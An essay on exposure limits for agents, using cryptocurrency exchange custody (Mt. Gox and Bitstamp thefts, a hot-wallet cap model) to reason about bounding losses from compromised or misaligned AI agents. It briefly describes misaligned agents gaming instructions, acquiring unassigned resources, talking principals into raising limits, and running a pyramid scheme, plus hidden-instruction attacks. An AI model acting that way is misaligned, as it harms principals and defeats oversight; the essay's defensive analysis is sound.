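# Limiting what a compromised or misaligned agent can lose: lessons from cryptocurrency custody

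## What an exposure limit caps, and what it assumes

An exposure limit is a rule that caps how much an agent can lose or spend. An agent here is anything that acts with someone else's resources, such as an employee with a company card, the server that pays out withdrawals at a cryptocurrency exchange, or an AI model that buys things for a user. Its principal is the person or organisation whose resources it uses. An agent that holds $100 and can reach nothing else can lose at most $100, even if it is careless, controlled by a thief, or pursuing aims that would appal its principal. Nobody has to understand the agent to be sure of that limit. Cryptocurrency exchanges, which hold and trade digital money for their customers, have used such limits since 2011, and developers now build similar ones for AI agents.

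The guarantee holds only if the agent "can reach nothing else", which is harder to ensure than it looks. The agent's browser might have a saved password for the principal's savings account, the $100 account might refill automatically from savings when it runs low, or the agent might be able to order goods on credit. In any of these cases, the agent could lose more than $100 even though the account balance is $100.

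### Keys, signatures and irreversible payments

Nakamoto's 2008 paper *Bitcoin*, which introduced the first cryptocurrency, proposed payments that go directly from one party to another, without a financial institution. A public ledger, the blockchain, records who owns what, and many computers hold copies of it. Ownership depends on a pair of keys. Whoever holds the private key, a secret number, can sign payments with it, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key.

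Jain, Felten and Goldfeder (2016), in *Determining an Optimal Threshold on the Online Reserves of a Bitcoin Exchange*, explain how a thief can use a stolen private key. Alice pays Bob by using her private key to sign a transaction that names Bob's address. If Mallory learns the key, she can sign a transaction that sends Alice's coins to her own address. The network cannot distinguish Mallory's signature from Alice's, and the Bitcoin protocol has no way to reverse the payment.

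A bank can often undo a mistaken or fraudulent transfer, but a blockchain transfer is usually permanent. Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, treat this as one of the main dangers of letting AI agents hold cryptocurrency, though they list exceptions. The companies behind some stablecoins, tokens pegged to an ordinary currency, can freeze funds, and the Ethereum blockchain has gone through at least one rollback. Outside such cases, the transferred funds can't be recovered, so a limit helps only if it is in place before the transfer.

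### Hot wallets, cold wallets and two kinds of limit

According to *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, a staff bulletin from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a crypto wallet stores private keys, not the assets themselves. A hot wallet keeps its keys online so that it can sign and send payments automatically. A cold wallet keeps them offline, on a USB drive or even a piece of paper, and people use it only through a deliberate procedure.

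An exchange generally wants both a hot wallet, because its customers expect to withdraw when they like, and a cold wallet, which can hold most of its reserves. When the hot wallet runs low, the exchange makes a refill, a transfer from protected reserves into the funds an agent can reach. Jain and colleagues point out that attackers can try the hot wallet at any time, while the cold wallet is most at risk when someone uses it, because signing a payment means temporarily removing the protection around the key. Moving coins from hot to cold doesn't expose the cold key, because it needs only the hot wallet's signature.

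The signing system is the component that holds or uses the keys and turns a request into a valid payment. It has its own name here because a thief can take funds without stealing a key, by getting the signing system to sign the wrong request.

The agent with $100 has a balance cap, which limits how much it can reach at one moment. An exchange that never keeps more than 500 bitcoins in its hot wallet has one too. A rate limit restricts how much can leave in a given period, say $100 a day, and it can apply to an agent with a million dollars within reach. Under a rate limit, the total loss depends on how long the losses continue before someone stops them. The same becomes true of a balance cap when refills are automatic. For example, a thief who empties a $100 wallet on Monday, and again on Tuesday after the overnight refill, has taken $200.

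### Making failure rarer, or making it smaller

Most security work, such as passwords, code review and training an AI model to ignore suspicious instructions, aims to make failures less likely. An exposure limit reduces the loss when a failure happens. If *p* is the chance that an agent fails in a given year and *L* is the loss when it does, the average yearly loss is *p* × *L*. An exposure limit reduces this average by lowering *L*, and leaves *p* roughly unchanged.

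However, two exchanges with the same average loss can face different risks of ruin. One might keep $100 million in a system with a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year, and another might keep $10 million in a system with a 1 in 10 chance. Both would lose $1 million a year on average. If each had $50 million to cover losses, one failure would ruin the first exchange, while the second could survive several.

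Jain and colleagues presented their work as a way to limit losses from Bitcoin theft. They assumed that thefts would happen periodically and asked how an exchange should divide its coins to lose less. Earlier research had mostly tried to make keys harder to steal or misuse.

A multi-signature wallet, which pays only when a set number of separate keys sign, is good at preventing theft but is not an exposure limit. If it needs two signatures out of three, a thief can't take anything with one stolen key, but a thief who obtains two valid signatures can take everything in the wallet.

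The case against relying on prevention alone predates cryptocurrency. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder observed that a secure system has to prevent all unauthorised use, and that to prove it does, its designers would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat. They thought nobody knew how to build a system without flaws. The designers of a cap have to prove only that the cap itself holds. That is still prevention, but it covers one component, which can be small, instead of the whole system. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms simple enough for people to inspect line by line, because ordinary use does not reveal their errors.

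### From least privilege to a purse with ten dollars in it

Exposure limits come from the principle of least privilege, described in the same 1975 paper, under which every program and every user works with the smallest set of permissions the job requires. The main benefit the paper gives is that this "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". The paper adds that misuse should be easier to trace, since fewer programs would have the permission in question. In one of its examples, an airline's reservation agents can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names they can supply, but cannot print the passenger list.

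Least privilege in this form limits what an agent may do, but not how much of it. A reservation agent with a long list of names could cancel a thousand bookings under the same permission that lets it cancel one. Nick Szabo, an early theorist of contracts written as software, made this criticism of access control generally in *Scarce Objects* (2004). He objected that it decides whether someone can use a resource but then leaves the use effectively unlimited. He argued that a grant of authority gives no more than necessary only if it is "finite in every dimension". He proposed tickets that are good for one use or a fixed number of uses, with further limits on how much each use may consume and how many tickets exist.

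In object-capability programming, another approach to the problem, a program can affect the outside world only through the references it holds. A reference is an unforgeable handle that points to a thing and permits its use. Szabo's objection applies here too if the reference allows unlimited use, but a reference to a purse with a fixed sum in it both grants access and limits the amount that can be spent.

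*Distributed Electronic Rights in JavaScript* (Miller, Van Cutsem and Tulloh, 2013) gives an example. Alice has $100 in her main purse at a bank and wants to buy something for $10 from Bob, whom she does not trust. Her program asks the bank for a new, empty purse, moves $10 into it and sends Bob a reference to that purse with her order. Bob does not trust Alice either, so before releasing the goods he asks the bank to move the $10 into a purse of his own. The bank checks that the purse Alice sent is one of its own, is in the right currency and holds at least $10 before transferring the money. Bob may still keep the money and deliver nothing, in which case Alice loses $10. Her other $90 is safe without a rule forbidding Bob from taking it, because the reference he received gives him no access to her main purse.

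The design goes back to *Capability-based Financial Instruments* (2000), a paper on contracts between parties who distrust one another. Some current proposals for AI agents are similar. *EP Bounded Capabilities* (2026) is a draft, not a standard, circulated through the IETF, the internet's main standards body. It describes an operator who lets an agent buy supplies up to a total sum and until an expiry date, with no human approving each purchase. The draft calls for a signed grant that states the ceiling and a shared, lasting record of what the agent has already reserved and spent. Without that record, ten copies of an agent, each with the same permission to spend up to $100, could spend $1,000 between them. In the purse design, the bank keeps the record.

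### Compromised agents and misaligned agents

A compromised agent is one that an outsider has taken over or tricked, while a misaligned agent itself pursues something its principal does not want. NIST, the US standards agency, draws a similar distinction in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The document lists deliberately planted backdoors and attacks on a model, such as instructions hidden in material the model will read. It separately lists uncompromised models that still game their instructions or pursue misaligned objectives. It also names least privilege among the measures organisations already apply to AI agents.

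The $100 bound is the same whether the agent is compromised, misaligned or makes an honest mistake, such as paying the wrong address. Other defences depend on the cause. An alarm that detects intruders does nothing about a misaligned agent, because there is no intruder. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the biggest complication in shared computers is that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user. A misaligned agent is always in that position. It has authorised access, may work close to its limits for months, and may want something other than money. Thefts from exchanges are therefore good evidence on whether limits hold against capable people who want coins, but more indirect evidence about AI systems with aims of their own.

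### Three assumptions

An agent with $100 can lose no more than $100 if it cannot change its limit or reach other resources, and if it can do only the kind of harm that the limit covers.

Saltzer and Schroeder discuss the problem of who can change a limit, using computer memory as an example. A hardware register holds a starting address and a bound, and confines a program to the memory between them. If the program could load new numbers into the register, there would be no protection, so only a supervisor program may load it. The hardware recognises the supervisor by a single bit. That bit also needs protecting, as does the table where the supervisor keeps the numbers. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the general difficulty by asking whether there is any way a user called O'Hara could get at file X. One has to check whether O'Hara has access, then whether O'Hara can change who has access,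 then whether O'Hara can change who is allowed to make that change, and so on.

For purses, the highest authority is the mint, the object that creates money. *The Need for Capability Policies* (Drossopoulou and Noble, 2013) sets out six rules for the design, one of which is that only someone with the mint can change the total amount of its currency. Programs can pass purses around safely, but anyone who gets hold of the mint can create money. The paper also shows that adding one harmless-looking function, which returns the mint a purse came from, would give untrusted programs the mint and destroy the security of the whole system. A limit that an employee can raise on request has a similar weak point if the agent can write a convincing request.

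An agent may be able to reach resources that its own list of permissions doesn't include. Blockchain Commons' *Least Necessary* describes the refinement of least privilege into least authority, which also takes indirect access into account. For example, a user with no permission to open a resource may have permission to run a program that can. Similarly, a hot-wallet server may be unable to touch the cold wallet but able to trigger a refill. AI agents may also acquire resources that their principals never gave them, and a cap on what the principal hands over does not cover these. Marino and Juels consider it possible that agents will learn to use cryptocurrency without anyone supplying the tools, and will raise funds by trading.

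An exposure limit also leaves some kinds of harm uncapped. This is a fairly minor concern for a hot wallet, because almost all the damage is lost coins, which the limit measures. But an agent with $100 and an email account could send a client list to a competitor without spending anything. A spending limit also doesn't help when the agent does harm by taking money in. Marino and Juels, who include funding and spending limits among the safeguards they want researchers to develop, give the example of an agent told to increase its cryptocurrency holdings. The agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that collects and pays out money automatically. The people who join lose their savings, while the agent's balance goes up.

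## 2011 to 2015: exchanges separate hot and cold storage

Customers of the first Bitcoin exchanges deposited coins by sending them to an address the exchange controlled. The exchange pooled the coins and recorded each customer's balance in its database. Mt. Gox, the largest exchange of the period, kept the keys to much of its pool in one file on a server, named wallet.dat in the original Bitcoin software. The file holds the private key of every address the wallet has used, plus 100 spare keys that the software generates in advance. Anyone who copied the file could spend whatever those keys controlled from any computer, and copying it left the original in place.

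*From Hodl to Heist* (Oosthoek and Doerr, 2020) found that early exchanges became insolvent after thefts because they had kept practically all their funds in hot wallets. Exchanges also risked losing the file that held their keys. The Polish exchange Bitomat accidentally deleted its keys in 2011 and lost about 17,000 bitcoins. Backups protect against accidental deletion, but a thief can steal them. In 2012 someone found an unencrypted backup of the American exchange Bitfloor's keys and took 24,000 bitcoins.

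### Forty exchanges, eighteen closures

In *Beware the Middleman* (2013), Moore and Christin made an early attempt to measure the danger. They collected the daily trading records of 40 exchanges up to January 2013, and counted an exchange as closed if it had made no trades for at least two weeks. They also searched forums and a Bitcoin wiki for reports of breaches and repayments to customers. Eighteen of the 40 exchanges had closed. Nine of the 40 had suffered a breach, and five of those nine had closed. The researchers found evidence about repayment for 11 of the closed exchanges, of which six claimed to have repaid their customers and five had not.

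Exchanges with higher trading volume were less likely to close but more likely to be breached. Each doubling of daily volume was associated with a 16% lower risk of closure and about two-thirds higher odds of a breach. The study estimated that an exchange that had run for a year had a 20% chance of a breach if it traded 275 bitcoins a day, and a 70% chance if it traded 5,570. Exchanges need volume to earn fees, but that volume also attracts thieves. The chance of a theft and the amount at stake therefore probably both rise as an exchange grows, which makes a cap on that amount more valuable.

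Breached exchanges closed at more than twice the rate of the others, but with only nine breaches, the difference could have been chance. The researchers could also count only publicly known breaches. Their model gave Mt. Gox, which traded over 43,000 bitcoins a day, about half the baseline risk of closing, although a thief had by then been stealing its bitcoins for fifteen months.

### How Mt. Gox lost 630,000 bitcoins

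Mt. Gox halted withdrawals and declared bankruptcy in early 2014. The best reconstruction of what happened comes from WizSec, a small group of independent investigators led by Kim Nilsson. In *The missing MtGox bitcoins*, Nilsson (2015) compared the coins Mt. Gox should have held with the coins it did hold. Nilsson used a leaked log of deposits and withdrawals to track changes in the expected holdings. The log did not go back to the exchange's beginning, so Nilsson set the starting level from a 424,242-bitcoin transaction that the owner, Mark Karpelès, made in 2011 to prove the exchange's holdings.

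The second figure was harder to get, because nobody outside Mt. Gox had a list of its addresses. The investigators matched log entries to payments on the blockchain, then looked for other addresses whose coins had been spent together with coins from the addresses they had already identified. This gave them over two million addresses. The two figures began to diverge in August 2011, and by the end of the year the gap was several hundred thousand bitcoins. By the middle of 2013 Mt. Gox had almost no coins left that it could spend.

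According to WizSec's *Breaking open the MtGox case, part 1* (2017), someone copied Mt. Gox's wallet.dat file in September 2011. The thief took the coins already there and kept taking those that customers later sent to the same addresses. By mid-2013 the thief had taken about 630,000 bitcoins. The thefts shrank over time because the copied file contained at most 100,000 keys, while the exchange kept creating new ones, eventually about four million. A shrinking share of deposits therefore went to addresses whose keys the thief had.

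The spare keys showed that the wallet had been copied. When a Bitcoin wallet pays out only part of a sum it has received, it sends the rest to a new address of its own as change. The thief's copy had the same queue of spare keys as the original. Nilsson (2018) reported in *Cracking* that the first 100 theft transactions sent their change to exactly the addresses that had been next in Mt. Gox's queue on the evening of 11 September 2011. Mt. Gox had meanwhile given some of these addresses to customers. When the thief's change arrived, the exchange's software treated it as deposits and credited 48 customers with a total of 44,300 bitcoins. Customers who did not report the mistake quickly withdrew most of that money.

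Nobody noticed for two years, partly because Mt. Gox already had losses to hide. Thieves had copied an earlier wallet file in March 2011 and taken 80,000 bitcoins, and in September a hacker with access to the database inflated some account balances and withdrew about 77,500 more. Nilsson argued that the exchange could not have a proper audit without revealing that it was insolvent. It kept quiet and tried to recover the losses by trading, which made matters worse.

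Another part may be how it used its cold storage. Mt. Gox kept private keys on paper, locked away. Its system automatically sent surplus coins from the hot wallet to these paper wallets, and staff scanned one in by hand when the hot wallet ran low. Nilsson, who knew little about how Mt. Gox managed its cold storage, suggested that staff may have kept refilling the hot wallet during the theft because they assumed that withdrawals were temporarily high and the coins would flow back later. This would explain how a theft of hot-wallet keys could exhaust the cold reserves. The thief did not need to take the refilled coins, because each deposit he diverted could no longer pay another customer's withdrawal, which then had to be paid from cold storage.

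### The hot/cold split, step by step

Mt. Gox had both kinds of wallet and still lost most of its coins, so an exchange also needs a rule for moving coins between them. In the simple version that Jain and colleagues describe, the exchange sets a ceiling on the hot wallet. It moves anything above the ceiling to the cold wallet, and when the hot wallet is empty, it moves enough coins back to reach the ceiling again. Here is one day at an imaginary exchange with 10,000 bitcoins and a ceiling of 500.

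| Event | Hot wallet | Cold wallet | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the day | 450 | 9,550 | |
| Customers deposit 120 | 570 | 9,550 | The customers |
| The exchange sweeps 70 offline | 500 | 9,620 | The hot wallet |
| Customers withdraw 500 | 0 | 9,620 | The hot wallet |
| The exchange refills the hot wallet | 500 | 9,120 | The cold wallet |

The sender signs each payment. The recipient contributes only an address, which is computed from the public key and need not be secret. A server can therefore pay into the cold wallet at any time without a signature from it. The cold wallet has to sign only when it sends funds to refill the hot wallet.

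An exchange may want a new cold address for each sweep. Making more keys once meant connecting the offline device, which exposed it. Jain and colleagues describe newer wallets that avoid this by giving the hot wallet a starting number from which it can compute a long series of addresses. The cold wallet computes the matching private keys from a different starting number, and it can stay offline until someone needs to spend the coins.

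Sweeps can thus be automatic and frequent at little extra risk. Automatic refills are riskier. If a program on an online server can get the cold wallet to sign at any time, a thief who controls that server can too, and the cold wallet no longer protects its funds. Refills therefore go through a deliberate procedure, which takes staff time and delays withdrawals when the hot wallet runs out. A lower ceiling on the hot wallet leaves less for a thief to steal but makes refills more frequent, and Jain and colleagues use a model to try to find the best size.

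### Bitstamp, January 2015

Bitstamp, then the world's third-largest Bitcoin exchange, lost about 19,000 bitcoins, worth $5.1 million, when a thief drained its hot wallet on 4 January 2015. The thief got none of the roughly 135,000 bitcoins in its cold wallet, so the exchange lost about an eighth of its reserves. In a statement reported by Fortune (2015), Bitstamp's chief executive called this "a small fraction" and promised to honour all balances in full. An eighth is not that small, but Bitstamp repaid the losses, rebuilt its systems and stayed in business. Coin Center's *Some perspective on Bitstamp* credited cold storage with preventing a worse loss, and contrasted the outcome with Mt. Gox.

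Bitstamp did not publish an account of the break-in, but an internal report leaked that summer. The exchange declined to tell CoinDesk whether the report was authentic (*Details of $5 Million Bitstamp Hack Revealed*, 2015), and had it removed from the web, according to Pick's *Leaked Report* (2015). According to the leaked report, the attackers spent weeks sending six employees messages tailored to their interests, including an offer of free tickets to a punk rock festival. In December a systems administrator opened a Word document that installed malware on his computer. On 29 December the attackers used his account to reach two servers, one holding the hot wallet's file and the other its passphrase, and apparently copied both.

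Bitstamp kept the passphrase on a separate server from the wallet and normally required a second proof of identity at login. But one administrator's account could reach both servers, and passages of the leaked report quoted in opsec's *Bitstamp* indicate that his laptop did not need the second proof while on the office network. The cold wallet's safety did not depend on either precaution.

The split also helped Bitstamp during the theft. cryptonewz (2015) traced the coins on the blockchain and found that the thief's address had received just over 6,000 bitcoins by four in the afternoon, and another 12,000 late that night and in the first hours of 5 January. Bitstamp then apparently began moving what was left into cold storage, about 4,200 bitcoins in half an hour. Both Bitstamp and the thief had the hot wallet's key by then, so whoever moved the coins first got them. Bitstamp could move them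 without fetching a key from a vault.

### Did cold storage help other exchanges?

*Revisiting the Risks of Bitcoin Currency Exchange Closure* (Moore, Christin and Szurdi, 2016) gave a fuller count. It covered 80 exchanges up to March 2015, of which 38 had closed and 25 had suffered a breach. "Breach" here includes accidental loss of keys, fraud by the operators and seizure by the authorities, as well as hacking. This time the researchers followed each exchange quarter by quarter, and found that the odds of an exchange closing in a given quarter were 13 times higher if it suffered a breach in that quarter.

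The researchers also recorded whether each exchange had ever advertised cold storage. They left this out of their statistical models because the information was missing for many exchanges, but their list allows a rough comparison. Eight of the 31 exchanges that advertised cold storage suffered a breach, and two of those eight had closed by March 2015. Among the exchanges listed as not using it, 12 suffered a breach, and seven of those had closed by then.

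This pattern would be expected if cold storage helped exchanges survive thefts, but it is weak evidence because there are very few cases and the exchanges that advertised cold storage were probably better run in other ways. Advertising cold storage is also poor evidence of how an exchange actually handled its keys. The list includes Bitfloor as a user of cold storage, but Oosthoek and Doerr describe its stolen backup as a copy of a cold wallet. Keeping the original keys offline doesn't protect the coins once an unencrypted copy is on a machine that attackers can reach.

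Oosthoek and Doerr studied 36 thefts that exchanges officially disclosed between 2011 and 2019, with total losses of at least 1,156,399 bitcoins. Mt. Gox accounts for nearly three-quarters of that total, based on the exchange's own figure of 850,000. They found that the coins were stolen from hot wallets in all but two cases. This is hardly surprising for the early years, when there was little in cold storage to steal. The later thefts are better evidence that cold storage protects coins, because exchanges increasingly kept most of their coins offline by then.

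Thefts of more than 10,000 bitcoins were fairly common in the early part of the data and absent in 2018 and 2019. Over the same period, the dollar value of thefts rose. In 2019 thieves took 7,000 bitcoins from Binance, far fewer than Bitstamp had lost, but they were worth about $60 million. A balance cap set in bitcoins allows a larger dollar loss each time the price rises, so an exchange has to keep revising it.

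Breaches seem to have become less likely to close an exchange as the industry grew. In *Cryptocurrency Exchange Closure Revisited (Again)* (2022), Mukherjee and Moore examined 822 exchanges and found that 40% had closed, but the link between breaches and closure was weak in one analysis and absent in another. Better storage could explain this, as could larger profits from which to repay customers. The study included only 32 known breaches, too few to separate the two explanations.

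### Why a cap of 5,000 allowed a loss of nearly 19,000

CoinDesk quotes the leaked Bitstamp report as stating that the hot wallet never held more than 5,000 bitcoins at once, yet the thief took over 18,000 in a day. The report says this was possible because customers kept making deposits. Bitcoin's price was falling that weekend, and many people were sending coins to the exchange to sell. Their deposits arrived at addresses whose keys the thief had copied. Bitstamp would normally have moved any surplus to cold storage, but the thief took the coins before a surplus built up, so the balance could stay under its cap all day while the losses grew.

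Suppose a hot wallet holds *B* when a theft begins. Before anyone cuts the thief off, customers deposit *D* and the exchange sends refills totalling *R*. The thief can take up to

*B* + *D* + *R*.

A balance cap limits only *B*. If the leaked figures are right, *B* was at most 5,000 at Bitstamp, so well over 13,000 of the stolen coins arrived after the theft had begun. At Mt. Gox the thief had most of two years, and deposits over that time could have been much larger than the wallet's balance on the first day.

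Refills are the more dangerous of the two inflows, because they come out of the reserves that the cap is supposed to protect. In the imaginary exchange above, the hot wallet never holds more than 500 bitcoins. But if it is refilled each morning, a thief who empties it each night takes 5,000 bitcoins in ten days, half of everything the exchange had. The cap limits each theft, but it doesn't limit the total as long as someone keeps signing the refills.

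An exchange can control both inflows. It can reduce *D* by giving customers deposit addresses whose keys are offline, although it will then need more refills to pay withdrawals. After a theft, it can tell customers to stop using the old addresses, as Bitstamp did. To control *R*, staff can check before each refill that the coins that left the hot wallet match the withdrawals customers requested. Nilsson made essentially the same comparison from outside, years later and with incomplete records. Mt. Gox had the full records, and by the end of 2011 the check would have found a gap of several hundred thousand bitcoins. An exchange can also limit how much it refills in a day, which adds a rate limit to the balance cap and gives people more time to notice a theft.

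The check has to come before the refill is signed, because there may be little time afterwards. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) reports that most of the $6.3 billion stolen from Binance in October 2026 left in about twenty minutes.

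## 2016: a model of how much to keep within reach

An exchange that keeps very little in its hot wallet has to refill it often, and every refill uses the cold wallet's key, so a cap on the hot wallet can be too low as well as too high. Jain and colleagues built a model to find the cap at which an exchange would lose the fewest coins over time. They thought researchers and companies had underrated the risk of refills and increasingly presented cold storage as the answer to most problems in Bitcoin security. Coinbase, for example, told customers that it stored up to 97% of their bitcoins offline.

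### The rules of the model

The exchange in the model has one hot wallet and one cold wallet. Customers deposit into and withdraw from the hot wallet, one bitcoin at a time, and occasionally a thief empties it. Deposits, withdrawals and hot-wallet thefts each follow a Poisson process, which means they happen at a steady average rate and the chance of one in the next minute doesn't depend on how long ago the last one was.

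The exchange follows the rule already described. It moves anything above the cap offline, which adds no risk, and refills the hot wallet as soon as customers or a thief have emptied it. Each refill carries a fixed chance that a thief takes the whole cold wallet.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the paper's example |
|---|---|---|
| λd | Deposits per hour | 80 |
| λw | Withdrawals per hour | 78 |
| λth | Hot-wallet thefts per hour | 0.01, or one every 100 hours |
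| *p* | Chance that a refill leads to the theft of the cold wallet | 0.01 |
| μ | The cap on the hot wallet, in bitcoins | To be chosen |
| γ | Average share of the cap that a hot-wallet thief gets | 0.84 |
| *X* | Average hours from one refill to the next | Depends on μ |
| *B* | Expected coins in both wallets together after a long time | Depends on μ |

Without thefts, this exchange would gain two bitcoins an hour. The question is which μ gives the largest *B*.

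### How long a full hot wallet lasts

Let *X*(k) be the expected number of hours until the hot wallet is empty if it holds k coins now. Consider an interval t so short that at most one event can happen in it. A deposit has probability λd·t and takes the wallet to k + 1 coins. A withdrawal has probability λw·t and takes it to k − 1, and a theft has probability λth·t and takes it to zero. Otherwise nothing changes. The expected time is t plus the average of what remains afterwards:

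X(k) = t + λd·t·X(k+1) + λw·t·X(k−1) + λth·t·X(0) + [1 − (λd + λw + λth)·t]·X(k)

An empty wallet has no time left, so X(0) = 0. Subtracting X(k) from both sides and dividing by t gives

λd·X(k+1) − (λd + λw + λth)·X(k) + λw·X(k−1) + 1 = 0.

A full wallet needs its own equation, because a deposit then overflows into the cold wallet and leaves the hot wallet at μ:

(λw + λth)·X(μ) = 1 + λw·X(μ−1).

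Equations of this type have a standard solution:

X(k) = 1/λth + a₁·x₁^k + a₂·x₂^k.

Here x₁ and x₂ are the roots of λd·x² − (λd + λw + λth)·x + λw = 0, and the conditions at zero and at μ determine a₁ and a₂. Every refill returns the wallet to μ, so the average time between refills, *X*, is X(μ).

In the example, x₁ is about 1.00429 and x₂ about 0.97084. For a cap of 113 coins, a₁ is about −12.9 and a₂ about −87.1, so

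*X* = 100 − 12.9 × 1.00429^113 − 87.1 × 0.97084^113 ≈ 100 − 20.9 − 3.1 = 76 hours.

Raising the cap lengthens this time only up to a point. Customers hardly ever empty a very large hot wallet, because deposits exceed withdrawals on average. Thieves still empty it every 100 hours, so *X* levels off at 1/λth, which is 100.

### From refill times to a balance

The rest of the derivation uses the fact that a cold-wallet theft leaves the exchange with no coins. The exchange refills the hot wallet only when it is empty, so if a thief takes the cold wallet at that point, both wallets are empty. Any coins the exchange holds at the end must therefore have arrived since the last such theft.

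If each refill has a chance *p* of ending in a cold-wallet theft, there are on average 1/*p* refills per theft. Looking back from the end of a long run, the last cold-wallet theft was therefore about *X*/*p* hours ago. Since then the exchange has gained λd − λw coins an hour from its customers and lost γμ coins in each hot-wallet theft, or γμλth an hour. This gives

*B* = (*X*/*p*)(λd − λw − γμλth).

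With the example's values, the formula is largest at a cap of 113. The table compares that with a lower and a higher cap.

| Cap | Hours between refills | Days between cold-wallet thefts | Coins gained per hour, after hot-wallet thefts | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21 | 88 | 1.58 | about 3,330 |
| 113 | 76 | 317 | 1.05 | 7,988 |
| 200 | 98 | 408 | 0.32 | about 3,130 |

With a cap of 50 coins, a hot-wallet thief gets 42 on average, but the exchange loses all its reserves about every three months. With a cap of 200, the reserves last longer, but the average hot-wallet theft takes 168 of the 200 coins the exchange gains between thefts. With a cap above 238, hot-wallet thefts take more than the exchange earns.

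The balance changes little near the best cap. Jain and colleagues list the balance for every cap from 109 to 115, and the lowest is only 18 coins below the highest. If the rates were right, an exchange could miss the best cap by several coins and lose almost nothing.

### The simulation used the same assumptions

Jain and colleagues checked the formula against a simulation in which deposits, withdrawals and thefts happened at random times. For each cap, they averaged 1,000 runs of 20,000 hours, which is 200 times the average wait for a hot-wallet theft. The highest balance came at a cap of 114, while the formula gave 113. A smooth curve through the simulated results peaked at about 111, within 2% of the formula. Their 2018 version in the *Journal of Cybersecurity* also reports agreement within 2%.

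This shows that the algebra is about right, but it is no evidence about real exchanges, because the simulated customers and thieves followed the same rules as the formula. Jain and colleagues also had no way to calculate γ, so they chose 0.84 because it made the formula's curve match the simulation's. They hoped to derive γ later and to prove that the time of the last cold-wallet theft and the coins gained since then are independent, as the formula requires.

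γ rises with the cap. Solving the same random process for the hot wallet's average balance gives about 36 coins at a cap of 50 (72% of the cap), 87 at a cap of 113 (77%) and 168 at a cap of 200 (84%). Using these percentages instead of a constant 84% hardly changes the best cap, so the fitted γ is a minor weakness.

### A safer cold wallet should change the answer

The chance of a cold-wallet theft, *p*, only divides the formula's result, so halving *p* doubles the balance at every cap and leaves the best cap at 113. An exchange would get the same recommended cap whether its cold wallet was excellent or terrible. This is strange because, if refills were perfectly safe, an exchange in this model would have no reason to keep more than a coin or two online.

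The formula gives this result because it describes a run long enough to include several cold-wallet thefts, however rare they are. For a run of fixed length *T*, the formula needs an extra factor of roughly 1 − e^(−*pT*/*X*) to account for the chance that no cold-wallet theft has happened yet. With this factor, if *p* is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100 and the run again lasts 20,000 hours, the best cap falls from 113 to about 37. A cap can still be too low, but an exchange with safer refills can set a much lower one.

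The example's theft rates are also far higher than any on record. Jain and colleagues chose values convenient for the simulation, including one hot-wallet theft every 100 hours, or about 88 a year. In Moore and colleagues' data, only 25 of 80 exchanges had suffered any known breach in up to five years. If thieves emptied the hot wallet once every five years and the other values stayed the same, the formula's best cap would be about 615 coins. The exchange would then lose its cold wallet about once every 500 years, so the formula's "long run" would last many centuries.

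No exchange plans that far ahead, and few would survive even one theft of all their reserves. After such a theft, the model exchange starts again from zero, and its customers keep depositing at the same rate. Maximising the expected balance therefore treats a total loss as just a large loss, even though a real exchange would be unable to repay its customers. An exchange that mainly wanted to avoid ruin would refill less often and accept more frequent small losses, as long as it could cover each loss. At a cap of 200, the model exchange loses its reserves every 408 days instead of every 317, but its expected balance is less than half as large.

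### Large payments, busy days and deposits that go elsewhere

The choice of payment unit affects the model's results, although Jain and colleagues call their unit of one bitcoin arbitrary in a footnote and say they could as well have used the satoshi, a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin. When customers make many small payments, deposits and withdrawals mostly cancel out and the hot wallet's balance stays fairly steady, but a few large withdrawals in a row can empty it. If customers moved ten bitcoins at a time, with the same totals per hour and γ still at 0.84, the best cap would rise to about 150 and the expected balance would fall from 7,988 to about 1,120.

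Customers also tend to act at the same time. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that Bitcoin traffic has daily and weekly cycles, and that deposits may fall sharply after a large exchange shuts down. They suggest recalculating the rates every hour from recent records and adjusting the cap accordingly. Hourly updates would keep up with gradual changes but would be too late for a sudden rush of withdrawals.

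Another approach is to build the rushes into the model, as Hammerl (2025) does in *Optimal Control of Reserve Asset Portfolios for Stablecoins* for the similar problem of how much of a stablecoin's reserves its issuer should hold as cash. Purchases and redemptions in the model make further ones more likely, which produces the clusters seen in real trading. A hot wallet facing clustered withdrawals would need a larger buffer than one with the same average traffic spread evenly.

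At some exchanges, customers deposit straight into cold storage. *Pragmatic Analysis of Key Management for Cryptocurrency Custodians* (Takei and Shudo, 2024) describes this arrangement, which removes the deposits that refill the hot wallet in the model. At 78 withdrawals an hour, a cap of 113 coins would then last less than an hour and a half, and an exchange that refilled the wallet once a day would need to keep about 1,870 coins online.

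Takei and Shudo also report that exchanges have to screen withdrawals for signs of financial crime, which can take several hours. An exchange therefore doesn't have to refill its hot wallet as soon as it is empty, although the model requires it to. It can let several hours of requests build up and cover them with one refill, if customers will put up with the wait.

### Thieves who wait, or choose their target

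In the model, a thief takes whatever is in the hot wallet at one moment and then stops, but the Bitstamp thief kept collecting deposits for much of a day. The model also counts only the stolen coins as losses. According to the leaked report described by CoinDesk, Bitstamp had spent another $650,000 on investigators, developers and advisers, about 12% of the value of the stolen coins, and some of those costs were still rising.

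Thieves in the model also ignore the cap, but a real thief could copy the key and wait for the hot wallet to fill. *Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (2023), which proposes a way to store bitcoins behind time delays, considers an attacker who steals keys unnoticed and takes the money only when a delay runs out. If thieves in the model always waited for a full hot wallet, γ would rise to 1. This would reduce the expected balance by about 16% but lower the best cap only from 113 to about 104.

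Thieves may also prefer exchanges that keep more within reach. *Managing Cybersecurity* (2022) analyses this kind of attacker in a different setting, a company deciding how much data each employee may see. The attacker observes the company's decisions before picking a target. A strategic attacker targets the employee with the most exposed data, while an opportunistic one picks at random. The company does best by giving each employee access to the most valuable datasets, up to a cutoff set for that employee.

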